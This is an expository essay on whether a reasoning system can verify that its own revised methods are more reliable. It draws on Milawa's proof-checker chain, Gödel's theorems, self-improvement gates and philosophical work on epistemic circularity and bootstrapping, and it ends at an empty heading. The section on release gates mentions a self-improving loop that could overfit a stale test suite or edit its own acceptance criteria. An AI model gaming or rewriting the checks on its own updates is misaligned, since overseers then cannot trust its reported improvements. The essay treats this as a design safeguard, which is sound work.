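# Can a reasoning system verify that its own revised methods are more reliable?

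## What is to be verified, and by what

Some systems can change the way they reason. A program can patch its own code, a laboratory can use a language model to help train its replacement, and a mathematician can adopt a new rule of proof. Someone or something must then judge whether the change is an improvement, and often the only way to judge is to use the reasoning that the change would replace. Epistemologists, logicians and computer scientists have all worked on versions of this problem, mostly separately.

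In the main case, a system answers questions by a method M, such as a proof system, a learning rule or a trained model. It drafts a revision, M′, and must decide whether to adopt it. The successor is the system as it would be after adoption, and the gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects the draft. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) give the simplest version of this case in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. The present agent is a program p, the proposed update is a program q, and the gate is a procedure V that takes p and q, always halts, and returns either 1 (approve) or 0 (reject). In practice, V could be a test suite, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a model that developers train to score outputs). The score that actually matters is J, and V must rule on it even though J may be a quantity that no program can compute.

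### Where the gate sits

The most natural arrangement is for the system to check the draft method, M′, with the method it already has, M. Milawa works this way. It is a theorem prover, a program that finds and checks mathematical proofs, and Jared Davis built it for a doctorate he finished in 2009. Kookamara's *Milawa*, a short description of the project, describes a chain of proof checkers. The first, A, is short enough for mathematicians to vet in the ordinary way, by reading it and arguing over it. A then verifies a more powerful checker, B, which verifies C, and so on. Anyone who trusts A has a reason to trust the rest, but a flaw in A can also pass up the chain. Similarly, if M accepts an invalid inference, it can approve a draft that depends on that inference.

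Alternatively, M′ can judge itself. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought this was hopeless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that he compared using reason to vindicate reason with asking a man whether he is honest, since honest men and liars give the same answer. But M′ can still help verify itself by producing evidence for M to check. Moore, in *Milawa*, describes how Davis used each new, untrusted prover to find the proof of its own correctness. He then translated that proof into the smaller steps of the level below, which he already trusted, and had the trusted checker go through them. A bad proof would therefore not have got M′ accepted, even if M′ had been broken or dishonest.

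In the remaining arrangement, a separate part judges both M and M′, and neither can alter it. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes an example in which the component that proposes changes cannot edit the acceptance criteria. The gate never adopts a change solely because it passes a stale test suite, since a loop repeatedly tested on the same questions can come to fit only those questions. It counts only answers that an external check has confirmed, and ignores the model's own confidence. On one small model, this loop raised accuracy from 20% to 70% on questions kept out of the improvement process, and the gate rejected a candidate that lowered accuracy.

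That gate's developers also checked its rules exhaustively, over all 72 inputs that can reach it. This is good evidence that the gate decides as intended given its inputs, but the check doesn't cover where those inputs come from. If the answer key behind the external check is wrong, even a gate with flawless logic will approve the wrong changes. The answer key therefore belongs to the trusted base, the part of a system that everyone assumes is correct while checking the rest. A fixed gate also prevents the system from using a better way to judge revisions if it discovers one.

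### What a verdict can mean

"Accept" can stand for several different claims, and a gate that establishes one of them may leave the others open.

Reliability is the share of right answers that a method gives on a stated range of questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reliable source as one that mostly produces true beliefs, and the simplest way to estimate reliability is from a track record, by counting the true beliefs in a sample. The range has to be stated because a method might get 95% of school arithmetic questions right but only 10% of number theory questions.

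A formal theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. A reliable method can be inconsistent. Suppose a method answers 100 arithmetic questions and gets 99 right, but wrongly says that 91 is prime. If it also correctly says that 7 × 13 = 91, it has contradicted itself while being 99% reliable. For a trained model this is just one wrong answer, but a contradiction makes a theory in ordinary logic useless, because every statement follows from it.

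Soundness is stronger than consistency because a sound theory proves only truths, while a consistent one can prove falsehoods that don't contradict each other. A bookkeeper who starts from the wrong opening balance, for example, can keep accounts in which no two entries conflict but every balance is wrong. A sound method can still give fewer right answers than an unsound one. A sound prover that settles 40 questions out of 100 and leaves the rest unanswered gives 40 right answers, while a careless method that answers all 100 and gets ten wrong gives 90. Which is preferable depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

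A revised method is faithful to the old one if it accepts only what the old one could also have established. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how Milawa enforces this. Before the prover will switch to a new proof checker, the user must prove a "fidelity claim" using the current one. Roughly, the claim is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, there is a fully detailed proof of the same formula that the original checker would accept. The detailed proof must exist, but it need not be written out. Moore explains "sound", as applied to Milawa, as meaning faithful to a trusted checker. Faithfulness guarantees that the new checker proves nothing false only if the trusted checker proves nothing false, because a faithful replacement can prove the same false formulas as the trusted checker.

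Finally, Moser and colleagues define improvement by a score J, calling q a strict improvement over p when J(q) > J(p). A faithful revision may not meet this standard. Milawa's later checkers treat rewriting or case-splitting as a single step, which makes proofs much shorter, but every formula they can prove was already provable in the original system. J stays the same if it counts all provable formulas, but it probably rises if it counts what the prover can settle in an afternoon, because, as Davis and Myreen point out, the length of fully detailed proofs is what limits the original checker in practice. Whether "faster but no more accurate" counts as an improvement therefore depends on the choice of J.

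Moser and colleagues use "sound" in another sense, which can cause confusion. They call a gate sound if it approves only changes that improve the score, and complete if it approves every change that does. A gate that rejects everything is sound in this sense but useless. A sound gate can also approve an unsound theory if the theory it replaces scored worse.

All of this concerns the method as written, but what runs is a program on a machine. Davis and Myreen therefore divide the trustworthiness of a prover into three questions: whether its logic is sound and consistent, whether its source code is faithful to that logic, and whether the software underneath executes the source code correctly. They used another prover, HOL4, to prove all three for Milawa. For most systems, people have proved much less and assume that the underlying software executes the source code correctly.

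### Provability in symbols

Later arguments about self-verification use some basic logic. A formal theory T is a set of axioms and rules of inference for deriving theorems from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* introduces the idea in roughly this way. A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by one of the rules. A simple program can check a proof line by line, even if the proof took years to find.

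The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each whole number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the property always passes from one number to the next, then every number has it.

PA's axioms are about numbers and don't mention proofs. Kurt Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that "there is a proof of P in T" becomes a statement of arithmetic, which T itself may or may not prove. This statement is usually written □P and read "T proves P", with a subscript (□<sub>T</sub>P) when more than one theory is being discussed. P and □P are different claims, since "2 + 2 = 4" is about numbers and □(2 + 2 = 4) is about what one can derive from T's axioms.

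Several of the properties above now have short forms. Let ⊥ stand for a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1.

- T is consistent: ¬□⊥, which logicians also write Con(T).
- T is sound: □P → P, for every statement P. This is the reflection principle for T.
- T′ is faithful to T: □<sub>T′</sub>P → □<sub>T</sub>P, for every statement P.

Consistency is a special case of soundness. Substituting ⊥ for P in the reflection principle gives □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥. Reliability and improvement have no counterpart in the list because □ does not measure how many answers are right. Measuring them requires a score, such as J, defined outside the logic.

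A consistent theory can prove a falsehood, as an example built from PA shows. If the axioms of PA are true of the numbers, as nearly all mathematicians assume, then PA is consistent. Adding the axiom ¬Con(PA), which states that PA is inconsistent, gives a larger theory. If this theory led to a contradiction, PA would refute ¬Con(PA) and so prove Con(PA). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) states it as the claim that T, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency (T has to contain a certain amount of arithmetic, as PA does). The larger theory is therefore consistent, but it proves in one line that PA contains a proof of 0 = 1, which is false.

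Suppose instead that the revision adds Con(PA). That axiom is true, so the new theory is sound, but it is not faithful to PA because it proves something that PA cannot. It is hard to design a gate that separates this revision, which adds a truth, from the previous one, which adds a falsehood. A gate that somehow tested only for consistency would accept both, and a gate that required faithfulness would reject both.

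### Reliable, or more reliable

A gate can apply an absolute test, whether M′ is reliable, or a comparative one, whether M′ is more reliable than M. Moser and colleagues define strict improvement comparatively. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) also uses a comparative test in its design for a self-rewriting program, the Gödel machine. The program replaces its code only after proving that the replacement yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Utility depends on computing time as well as future success, so a rewrite that gives the same answers sooner can qualify. Milawa's fidelity claim makes a different kind of comparison, and supports only the conditional conclusion that if the old checker proves nothing false, neither does the new one.

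Showing that one method is more reliable than another, even repeatedly, does not show how reliable either one is. Suppose M and M′ answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and agree on 900. On each of the other 100, exactly one of them is right; say M′ is right on 70 and M on 30. M′ is then better by 40 questions, or 4 percentage points, and checking the answers to those 100 questions is enough to establish this. The 900 shared answers don't affect the comparison, but the reliability of M′ could be anything from 7%, if they are all wrong, to 97%, if they are all right.

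This makes the comparative question easier, but it also limits what the answer can be used for. Knowing that M′ is more reliable than its predecessor is often enough to decide whether to adopt it, but not how far to rely on it afterwards. The degree of reliance matters most when each method judges the next, because M′ will then determine whether M″ is adopted. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, a model that improved from 20% to 70% still got three in ten held-out questions wrong.

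An absolute answer may not show whether M′ is more reliable than M. If M′ is right 95% of the time and nobody has measured M, adopting M′ might reduce reliability. Measuring both methods on the same range would settle this, but it requires correct answers that come from neither method.

### Where the question comes from

The oldest version of this question is the problem of the criterion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the Pyrrhonian sceptics. We need a criterion to sort true beliefs from false ones, but to choose the right criterion we must already know which beliefs are true. Mathematical logic made the problem exact with Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Löb's theorem of 1955, which restricts what a theory can prove about its own soundness. Schmidhuber combined proof with self-modification in 2003. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for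 Self-Modifying AI*, began the line of work now known as agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, by asking when an agent would approve building another agent much like itself. Yudkowsky preferred proof to testing because testing leaves a separate chance of disaster at every self-modification, whereas a proof from true axioms adds none, though he also described the formalism as very far from how a realistic AI would work. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, added that an agent cannot predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, since it would then already be as smart, and so has to reason about the successor in general terms. They thought formal proof was the best available model of such reasoning, but doubted that real agents would ever base their behaviour on it entirely. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, extended the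 work to agents that weigh outcomes by probability and choose the action with the highest expected value.

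## Testing a method by its own answers

Measuring how often a method is right requires comparing its answers with correct ones. If the only answers available for comparison come from the same method, it will score 100% as long as it repeats itself, however unreliable it is. Philosophers use the term "epistemic circularity" for supporting the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. They disagree about what is wrong with it, and a few argue that there is nothing wrong with it in some cases.

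### Alston's track-record argument

William Alston named this problem epistemic circularity. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) uses sense perception as its main example. Suppose someone wants to show that perception is reliable and collects a large sample of perceptual beliefs. Each premise reports one belief and whether it was true. For example, Smith came to believe that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there was one. If 97% of the beliefs in the sample are true, the person concludes that perception is reliable.

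The second half of each premise also depends on perception, since somebody had to look to know that the goldfinch was there. Using a camera doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to look at the photograph, and the same problem arises with any further instrument. Arguing that perception must be reliable because it lets us predict events doesn't help either, since we find out whether the predictions came true by looking. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He thought that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning were all plausibly basic, though he did not claim to have proved it.

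"Perception is reliable" appears nowhere among the premises, so this is not the ordinary fallacy of assuming what one sets out to prove. The person takes the conclusion for granted only in practice, by trusting their eyes. Alston's surprising claim is that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. He lists four things that an argument might need in order to justify a belief:

1. The person is justified in believing the premises.
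2. The premises, if true, make the conclusion at least likely.
3. The person is justified in believing that the premises support the conclusion in this way. (Alston rejects this requirement, but grants it for the sake of argument.)
4. Drawing the inference is enough to justify the conclusion, even if nothing else does.

A good sample with 97% true beliefs supports the conclusion as well as any sample could, so the circularity does not weaken that support. But if people must already be justified in believing that perception is reliable before they can be justified in believing any of the premises, the inference cannot provide that justification. Whether the inference can justify its conclusion therefore depends on whether perceptual beliefs need this prior support. Alston thinks they don't. On his proposed principle, if it looks to someone as though there is a tree in front of them, and they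 believe it on that basis, they are justified unless they have a strong enough reason to think otherwise. They need not have any view about the reliability of perception.

Alston defends this principle with a regress argument. Suppose the look of the tree is not enough, and the person must also be justified in believing that such experiences are generally accurate. The experience and this belief together form a richer condition. By the same reasoning, the person would also have to be justified in believing that whoever meets the richer condition is generally right, and so on forever. At some point it has to be enough that a condition holds, even if no one has shown that it leads to truth. Alston sees no reason to go beyond the first condition, the look of the tree.

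Alston accepts two limits on the argument that perception is reliable. First, it cannot persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because they will doubt the premises too. At most it can lead someone who already relies on perception to believe explicitly that it is reliable. Second, nobody can show that everything they rely on is justified. Showing that the premises are justified requires a principle about when perceptual beliefs are justified. Alston holds, though he admits this is controversial, that such a principle can be true only if perception is reliable. Anyone defending the principle must therefore use the claim they set out to defend, that perception is reliable, which is circular in the ordinary sense. He concludes that nobody can ever justify a belief and everything it rests on, although many beliefs are justified.

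Even if Alston is right that a system with a reliable method can justifiably come to believe the method is reliable by testing it on its own answers, a system with an unreliable method could run the same test and get the same result. Alston later acknowledged this. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its practitioners can use its track record to show that it is. A gate is meant to tell reliable methods from unreliable ones, and this test doesn't help anyone do that.

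### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel published the best-known case against such arguments in 2000. His target was reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In his example, Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes from this alone that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. She does the same with each day's reading, and after many days she infers that the gauge is reliable.

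Every step uses a reliable process: her eyesight, the gauge, simple logic and induction from a decent sample. Reliabilism therefore implies that her conclusion is justified. But she has never compared the gauge with anything except itself. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping and took it to show that reliabilism is false.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the difficulty extends to any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable, because they can then use this knowledge to "discover" that it is reliable. He called this the problem of easy knowledge. It can arise even without induction. Melchior's *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* discusses one of Cohen's examples, in which someone sees that a table looks red and concludes that it is red. From this they deduce that it isn't a white table under a red light, although such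 a table would have looked exactly the same.

Melchior argues that a second gauge doesn't solve Roxanne's problem, because she then needs a reason to trust the two gauges together. If two sources could establish each other's reliability, she could treat the same gauge on Monday and on Tuesday as two sources, and she would again be using a gauge to confirm its own reliability. Agreement between two gauges is some evidence of reliability if their faults are unrelated, because gauges giving random readings would seldom agree for long. But two gauges from the same badly calibrated batch will agree every day even though both are wrong.

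### What Roxanne did wrong

An old idea holds that a test can support a claim only if the test could have counted against the claim. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, makes this precise by defining a no-lose investigation. Before it starts, the investigator has no justification for the claim, but knows that the investigation will not give them justification for denying it, and that they will end up with justification for believing it if it is true. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, apart from special cases such as memory loss.

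He illustrates the point with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. Giacomo tells stories all evening, and they all happen to be true. The king learns nothing, because his orders ensured that he would hear the same sort of story either way. Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it, because the process by which people know that they are conscious is surely a good one, yet it can never tell anyone that they are unconscious. Titelbaum replies that nobody can begin that investigation without already having the answer, whereas Roxanne begins hers with no idea whether the gauge works.

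Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, thinks Roxanne goes wrong much earlier, on the first morning, when she believes a gauge she has no reason to think reliable. He argues that if she is allowed this step, there is no good point at which to object to her later reasoning. Suppose the gauge has five possible readings and she is entitled to believe all ten readings she has taken. She must then accept that it has been right ten times running. A gauge giving random readings would be right that often only about once in ten million attempts, so it would be absurd for her to stay undecided about its reliability. Since she clearly hasn't learned that the gauge is reliable, she was not entitled to believe the readings.

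But she shouldn't ignore the gauge either, since it may well be reliable. Barnett's rule is that her confidence in each answer should equal the source's expected reliability, which is the average of its possible reliabilities weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

expected reliability = Σ n × Pr(the source is right n% of the time), with n as a percentage.

If someone thinks a source is equally likely to be always right or right half the time, she should expect it to be right ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75% of the time. She should then be 75% confident in whatever it tells her, if she has no other evidence about the answer and the source doesn't favour one answer. If she now grades the source by its own answers, giving each answer 75% of a mark, it scores 75%, the figure she started with.

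The rule also applies to subtler mistakes. Barnett adapts a case in which Charles knows that his barometer is either 95% or 100% reliable and thinks the two equally likely. He should be 97.5% confident in each reading. Instead he treats every reading as certain, so after 100 days he believes the barometer has a perfect record. A 95% reliable barometer would get through 100 days without an error only about once in 170 attempts, so he concludes that his must be 100% reliable. But he believes in the perfect record only because he rounded 97.5% up to 100%. Anyone who treats a very good set of answers as a perfect answer key makes the same mistake.

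### Easy knowledge or scepticism

The obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they get any knowledge from it, brings back the problem of the criterion. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, people can know that a source is reliable only if they first know that some of the beliefs it produces are true. A different source could supply those truths, but they would first need to know that it was reliable too. Because people have only so many sources, they must eventually return to one they have already used, so if both requirements hold, nobody knows anything.

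Externalists have a serious reply to Vogel. They hold that facts a believer cannot recognise, such as the actual reliability of a gauge, can help to justify a belief. James Van Cleve argues that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping will lead to scepticism, so it is better to accept some easy knowledge. Michael Bergmann considers bootstrapping harmless when nobody doubts the source or ought to, but useless otherwise. Melchior (2020), in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, adds that something like it happens in every childhood. Small children form beliefs about the world for years before they understand that their senses might mislead them, and they later rely on what they have seen and heard to conclude that their senses are reliable.

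Someone could avoid both easy knowledge and scepticism by denying closure, the principle that if we know one thing and know that it entails another, we also know the other. Roxanne might then know that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full" without knowing that the gauge is right. Few philosophers like this option. Barnett only sketches his alternative, which is to treat people's own faculties differently from external sources. Roxanne needs a reason to trust a gauge or a stranger, but perhaps she can use her own memory and reasoning without such a reason, and then use them to investigate themselves. On this division, a system considering a revision M′ would count its present method M as its own faculty and M′ as an external source, which it should not trust without a reason.

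The dispute about knowledge may not matter much for the design of a gate, though. Melchior argues in *Knowing and Checking* that checking a claim requires a sensitive method, whereas knowing it does not. A method is sensitive if it would not have led to the belief had the belief been false. Roxanne would have concluded that her gauge was reliable even if it had been broken, so she has not checked it, whether or not an externalist would say that she knows. A dipstick would let her check, because a broken gauge would eventually disagree with it. Unlike perception in Alston's argument, a fuel gauge is not a basic source. Whether a system can check its own method therefore depends largely on whether it can find out the answers without using that method.

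### Rules that prove themselves sound

Reasoning itself is the hardest case, because we can check it only by reasoning. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that from A and "if A then B" one may infer B. The standard argument that this rule never leads from truths to a falsehood goes as follows. Suppose that "A" and "if A then B" are both true. Then A, and if A then B. It follows that B, so "B" is true. The step to B uses modus ponens. Philosophers call such an argument rule-circular because it relies on the rule it defends to reach its conclusion, even though the rule is not one of its premises.

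Michael Dummett argued in *The Justification of Deduction* (1973) that the value of a rule-circular argument depends on its purpose. The argument is useless for persuading someone who doubts the rule, but it may explain to someone who accepts the rule why the rule works. This is close to Alston's view of perception. Barnett calls it an open question whether rule-circular arguments are defective at all.

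A made-up word shows how little they can establish. Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk" in 1960, in *The Runabout Inference-Ticket*, to attack the idea that a logical word can get its meaning from any rules we like. Tonk has two rules:

- From A, infer "A tonk B", whatever B is.
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

The rules for "tonk" let anyone infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Together they lead from "snow is white" to "snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", and then to "the moon is made of cheese". But a tonk-user can defend the second rule exactly as everyone else defends modus ponens. Suppose "A tonk B" is true. Then A tonk B, so B, and so "B" is true. The first rule has a matching defence. Susan Haack pointed out in 1976 that the same kind of argument also defends a fallacy people really commit, inferring A from B and "if A then B". A tonk-user can also derive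 "tonk is sound" from "snow is white" in just two steps, and then derive "tonk is unsound" in two more.

Paul Boghossian nevertheless defended rule-circular arguments for some rules in *How Are Objective Epistemic Reasons Possible?* (2001). To understand the word "if", he argued, a person must already be disposed to reason by modus ponens, so they are entitled to use the rule without first defending it. No possible meaning of "A tonk B" makes both of its rules valid, so tonk has no coherent meaning and gives no such entitlement. This argument separates modus ponens from tonk, but it relies on a theory of meaning, and anyone applying that theory has to reason logically.

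Nuel Belnap's answer, in *Tonk, Plonk and Plink* (1962), is easier to turn into a test that revisions must pass. He required that if a statement doesn't contain a new connective but can be proved with it, the statement must already have been provable without it. Tonk fails because it makes "0 = 1" provable. This requirement is nearly the same as requiring a revision to be faithful, so it would also rule out a true new axiom such as Con(PA).

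In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepts that we have to use induction and our preference for simple explanations to judge whether to trust them. He thinks this is fine, because the alternatives are to examine our minds with something other than our minds, which nobody can do, or to stop examining them. He distinguishes such reflection from circular argument because everything remains open to question, and a person who reflects honestly on how they think may discover that some of their thinking is faulty.

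Yudkowsky doesn't claim that his argument would convince every possible mind. He imagines beings who expect whatever has happened most often in the past to be the least likely to happen next. Asked why they keep using a principle that has always failed, they answer that it has never worked before. Their principle supports its own use, just as ours does. Yudkowsky also considers the worry that most minds, if made at random and left to become self-consistent, would settle on something false. He answers that human minds were produced by natural selection, which was not a random process. We learned about natural selection by using those minds, so Alston would call this answer epistemically circular. It is probably still the right answer for a person to give, but it is much less reassuring about a mind with an unknown history.

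### Grading a revision by the old answers

Unlike Roxanne, a system considering a revision has two methods and can compare them. Suppose the old method is right on 90% of a large set of yes-or-no questions, and there are two candidate revisions. Revision A is right on 95%, and its errors are independent of the old method's. Revision B repeats all the old method's errors and adds errors on another 5% of the questions, so it is right on 85%. The system can check the revisions only against its old answers.

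Revision A agrees with the old method on 86% of the questions. Both are right on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Revision B agrees with the old method on all but the 5% of questions where B has added errors.

| Method | Actually right | Score when graded by the old answers |
|---|---|---|
| Revision A | 95% | 86% |
| Old method | 90% | 100% |
| Revision B | 85% | 95% |

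Revision A is the most accurate of the three methods but gets the lowest grade, nine points below Revision B, the least accurate. The grader marks every disagreement with the old method as an error. On 1,000 questions, Revision A loses 95 marks for correcting 95 of the old method's 100 errors, and another 45 for its own errors on questions that the old method got right. Revision B gets 100 marks for repeating the old method's errors. A perfect method would score 90%, five points below Revision B.

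Old answers can still be useful for grading if every candidate's errors are independent of the old method's. A candidate that was right on a fraction r of the questions would then agree with the old method on 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r), or 0.1 + 0.8r, of them. This increases with r, so the better candidate would get the better grade. Someone who knew that the old method was 90% accurate could even calculate from 86% agreement that a candidate was 95% accurate. For Revision B, the same calculation gives an impossible accuracy of about 106%, which shows that its errors are not independent, but finding this out requires knowing how reliable the old method is. Independence is also unlikely when a revision starts as a copy of the old method or learns from its answers, and the same problem arises when one language model grades another.

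Titelbaum's diagnosis doesn't cover this case. Grading the old method by its own answers is a no-lose investigation, but a revision graded by those answers can easily fail, and both revisions lose marks. In Melchior's terms, the test is sensitive to new errors but insensitive to inherited ones. Barnett's diagnosis fits better, because the grader has treated answers that are 90% reliable as certain. If it lowered its confidence in each answer to 90%, it would no longer treat every disagreement as the revision's error. It still couldn't tell which disagreements were corrections, and it is a further question whether it could ever expect a revision to do better than itself. An outside check of the 140 questions on which Revision A and the old method disagree would settle which of the two is more reliable.

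### What a method can learn from its own failures

A system without an outside check can still find evidence against its method. Suppose the method answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions twice, with each question reworded the second time, and gives opposite answers to 120 of them. One answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 120 of the 2,000 answers are errors and the method was right at most 94% of the time. Matching answers throughout would not have established any errors, but the method could still have been wrong about everything.

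If a system concludes that it has contradicted itself, it has made an error somewhere, even though it must use its own method to spot contradictions and that method may be bad at this too. Either one of the conflicting answers is false, or the conclusion that they conflict is. A conclusion that it has made no errors offers no such guarantee, because the method may have missed them.

Barnett finds a similar asymmetry in what sources tell us about themselves. Carol is on an island where everyone is either a knight, who always answers correctly, or a fool, who answers at random. She meets an islander who she thinks is equally likely to be either. If he says that another islander is a knight, which she had thought equally likely to be true or false, she should be 75% confident that it is true. If he says that he himself is a knight, she should be only two-thirds confident, because all knights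 and half of fools say this. If he says that he is a fool, she can be certain of it, since no knight would say so.

The islander's claim to be a knight did raise Carol's confidence that he was one from a half to two-thirds, so self-testing isn't always worthless. Keith DeRose made roughly this point in defence of Descartes, who had used reason to defend reason. DeRose argued that reason could have undermined itself, so finding that it doesn't has some value. Barnett replies that this helps only against the possibility of random error. Suppose Carol thinks the islander is equally likely to be a knight, a knave who always answers wrongly, or someone who answers at random. A knave would also claim to be a knight, so when the islander says he is a knight, the chance that he is one rises from a third to two-fifths, and so does the chance that he is a knave. His expected reliability therefore stays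 at 50%.

Roxanne can make a little progress in the same way. In Titelbaum's version of the story, her brother may drive the car or add fuel before she looks at the gauge, so she couldn't learn anything from a pattern in the readings. But if nobody else uses the car, the readings could expose a fault. If the gauge reads "¼" in the morning and "full" that evening, and she hasn't bought any fuel, something is wrong with it. Because such a fault could show up, she can rule out a needle that is stuck or moves at random if the readings fall steadily as she drives and rise when she fills up. But a gauge that always reads a quarter of a tank too high while she drives would also pass this test, and she would discover the fault only when the car stopped with the needle at "¼".

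## Whether a method can rate another above itself

A system that is only 70% sure of an answer need not count a revised method's disagreement as a mistake. It can't expect to do better by changing its confidence to another specific level, such as 80%. But it can expect another method to do better than itself if it doesn't yet know what that method will answer.

### Lewis on immodest methods

The philosopher David Lewis raised the issue in 1971 for inductive methods, which are rules for how strongly to believe each hypothesis given the evidence. One can use an inductive method to estimate any quantity, such as the speed of a racehorse, by averaging its possible values weighted by their probabilities. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, Lewis points out that a method's accuracy is also a quantity, so one can use a method to estimate the accuracy of every candidate, including itself. He calls a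 method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate.

Anyone looking for the most accurate method must use some method to estimate accuracy, and different methods may give different rankings. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where readers must pick a magazine before they can look up which is best. He also says that immodesty is no evidence of reliability, because of epistemic circularity. For example, a crystal-gazer may well see "Yes" when she asks her crystal ball whether crystal-gazing works.

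On the other hand, if a method is not immodest, and so rates another method above itself, that is a good reason not to trust it. Suppose someone trusts method A, and A estimates that B is more accurate. If they trust A and want accuracy, they should switch to B. If B in turn estimates that C is more accurate, they should switch again, and they can stop only when they reach an immodest method. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for stable trust, though not sufficient. His argument assumes that trusting a method includes trusting its estimates of accuracy. This is reasonable for a system's whole way of reasoning, but people often trust a weather forecaster about rain without trusting her about which forecaster is best.

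The requirement would be very useful if few methods met it, and Lewis at first thought he had found such a case. Rudolf Carnap had described a family of inductive methods that differ only in their caution, measured by a number λ. Each method adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, split evenly among the possible kinds. If eight of ten balls drawn from an urn are red and the only other colour is white, the method with λ = 0 gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. With λ = 10, the chance is (8 + 5)/20 = 65%. Lewis argued that on any given sample exactly one value of λ is immodest, if accuracy means low squared error. Unfortunately, that value is sometimes λ = 0, which after a single red ball gives the next ball a 100% chance of being red. Lewis preferred to look for a different measure of accuracy than to give up immodesty.

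Spielman (1972) argued in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* that Lewis had set up his equations wrongly. Lewis (1974) explains in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* that the proposed remedy is to ignore, when estimating accuracy, circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. With this change, every λ-method is immodest on any evidence, so the person who says 80% and the person who says 65% each estimate that their own method is the most accurate. Spielman concluded that the criterion was "of no value", and he was right as far as choosing among these methods goes. But Lewis's argument that immodesty is necessary doesn't depend on how many methods are immodest.

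### Why a bare change of belief looks like a loss

The same thing happens with degrees of belief in general, and a little algebra shows why. The algebra requires a measure of accuracy, since a belief held to degree 0.7 isn't simply right or wrong. Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, calls it "somewhat mysterious" in what sense such beliefs get things right at all. A common choice of measure is the Brier score. One version, given in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules*, is (Y − q)², where q is the degree of belief and Y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

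Suppose a system believes a claim to degree p and wonders how it would score if it believed the claim to degree q instead. By its own lights, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p. A system at 0.7 therefore expects a score of 0.21 if it stays at 0.7 and 0.22 if it moves to 0.8. Moving to certainty would be worse, with an expected score of 0.30. The expected loss grows with the square of the distance moved, so the system will rank such revisions by how close they are to its current belief.

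Scores with this property are called strictly proper. Pruss (2021) defines a score as proper if, calculated from any set of probabilities, the expected score of that set is at least as good as that of any alternative, and strictly proper if it is always better. Some natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and the truth, a system at 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 if it kept q at 0.7 and 0.30 if it raised q to 1. It would then have a reason to become certain without learning anything.

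Strictly proper scores guarantee immodesty, so choosing one needs an independent reason. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* gives the practical reason that an agent who makes rational decisions will measure the expected loss from inaccurate beliefs by such a score. For example, suppose someone offers the system a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, at a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the system buys if the price is below its degree of belief q. If the claim is true, the system misses an average profit of (1 − q)²/2 per offer because it declines tickets priced above q. If the claim is false, it loses an average of q²/2 per offer because it buys tickets priced below q. In both cases, its average loss compared with someone who knows the truth is exactly half its Brier score. A different score would be appropriate for other kinds of bets.

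Under a strictly proper score, any degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability are immodest, meaning that someone who holds them expects them to score better than any alternative. For example, if the score is squared error, where lower is better, a system that gives a claim a probability of 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 for itself and 0.46 for a rival that gives the claim 0.2. The rival expects 0.16 for itself and 0.41 for the system. *How permissive is rationality?* (2021), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, compares immodesty to arrogance, which may be excusable in a very competent person but is a further vice in an incompetent one.

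### Revisions that a system can endorse

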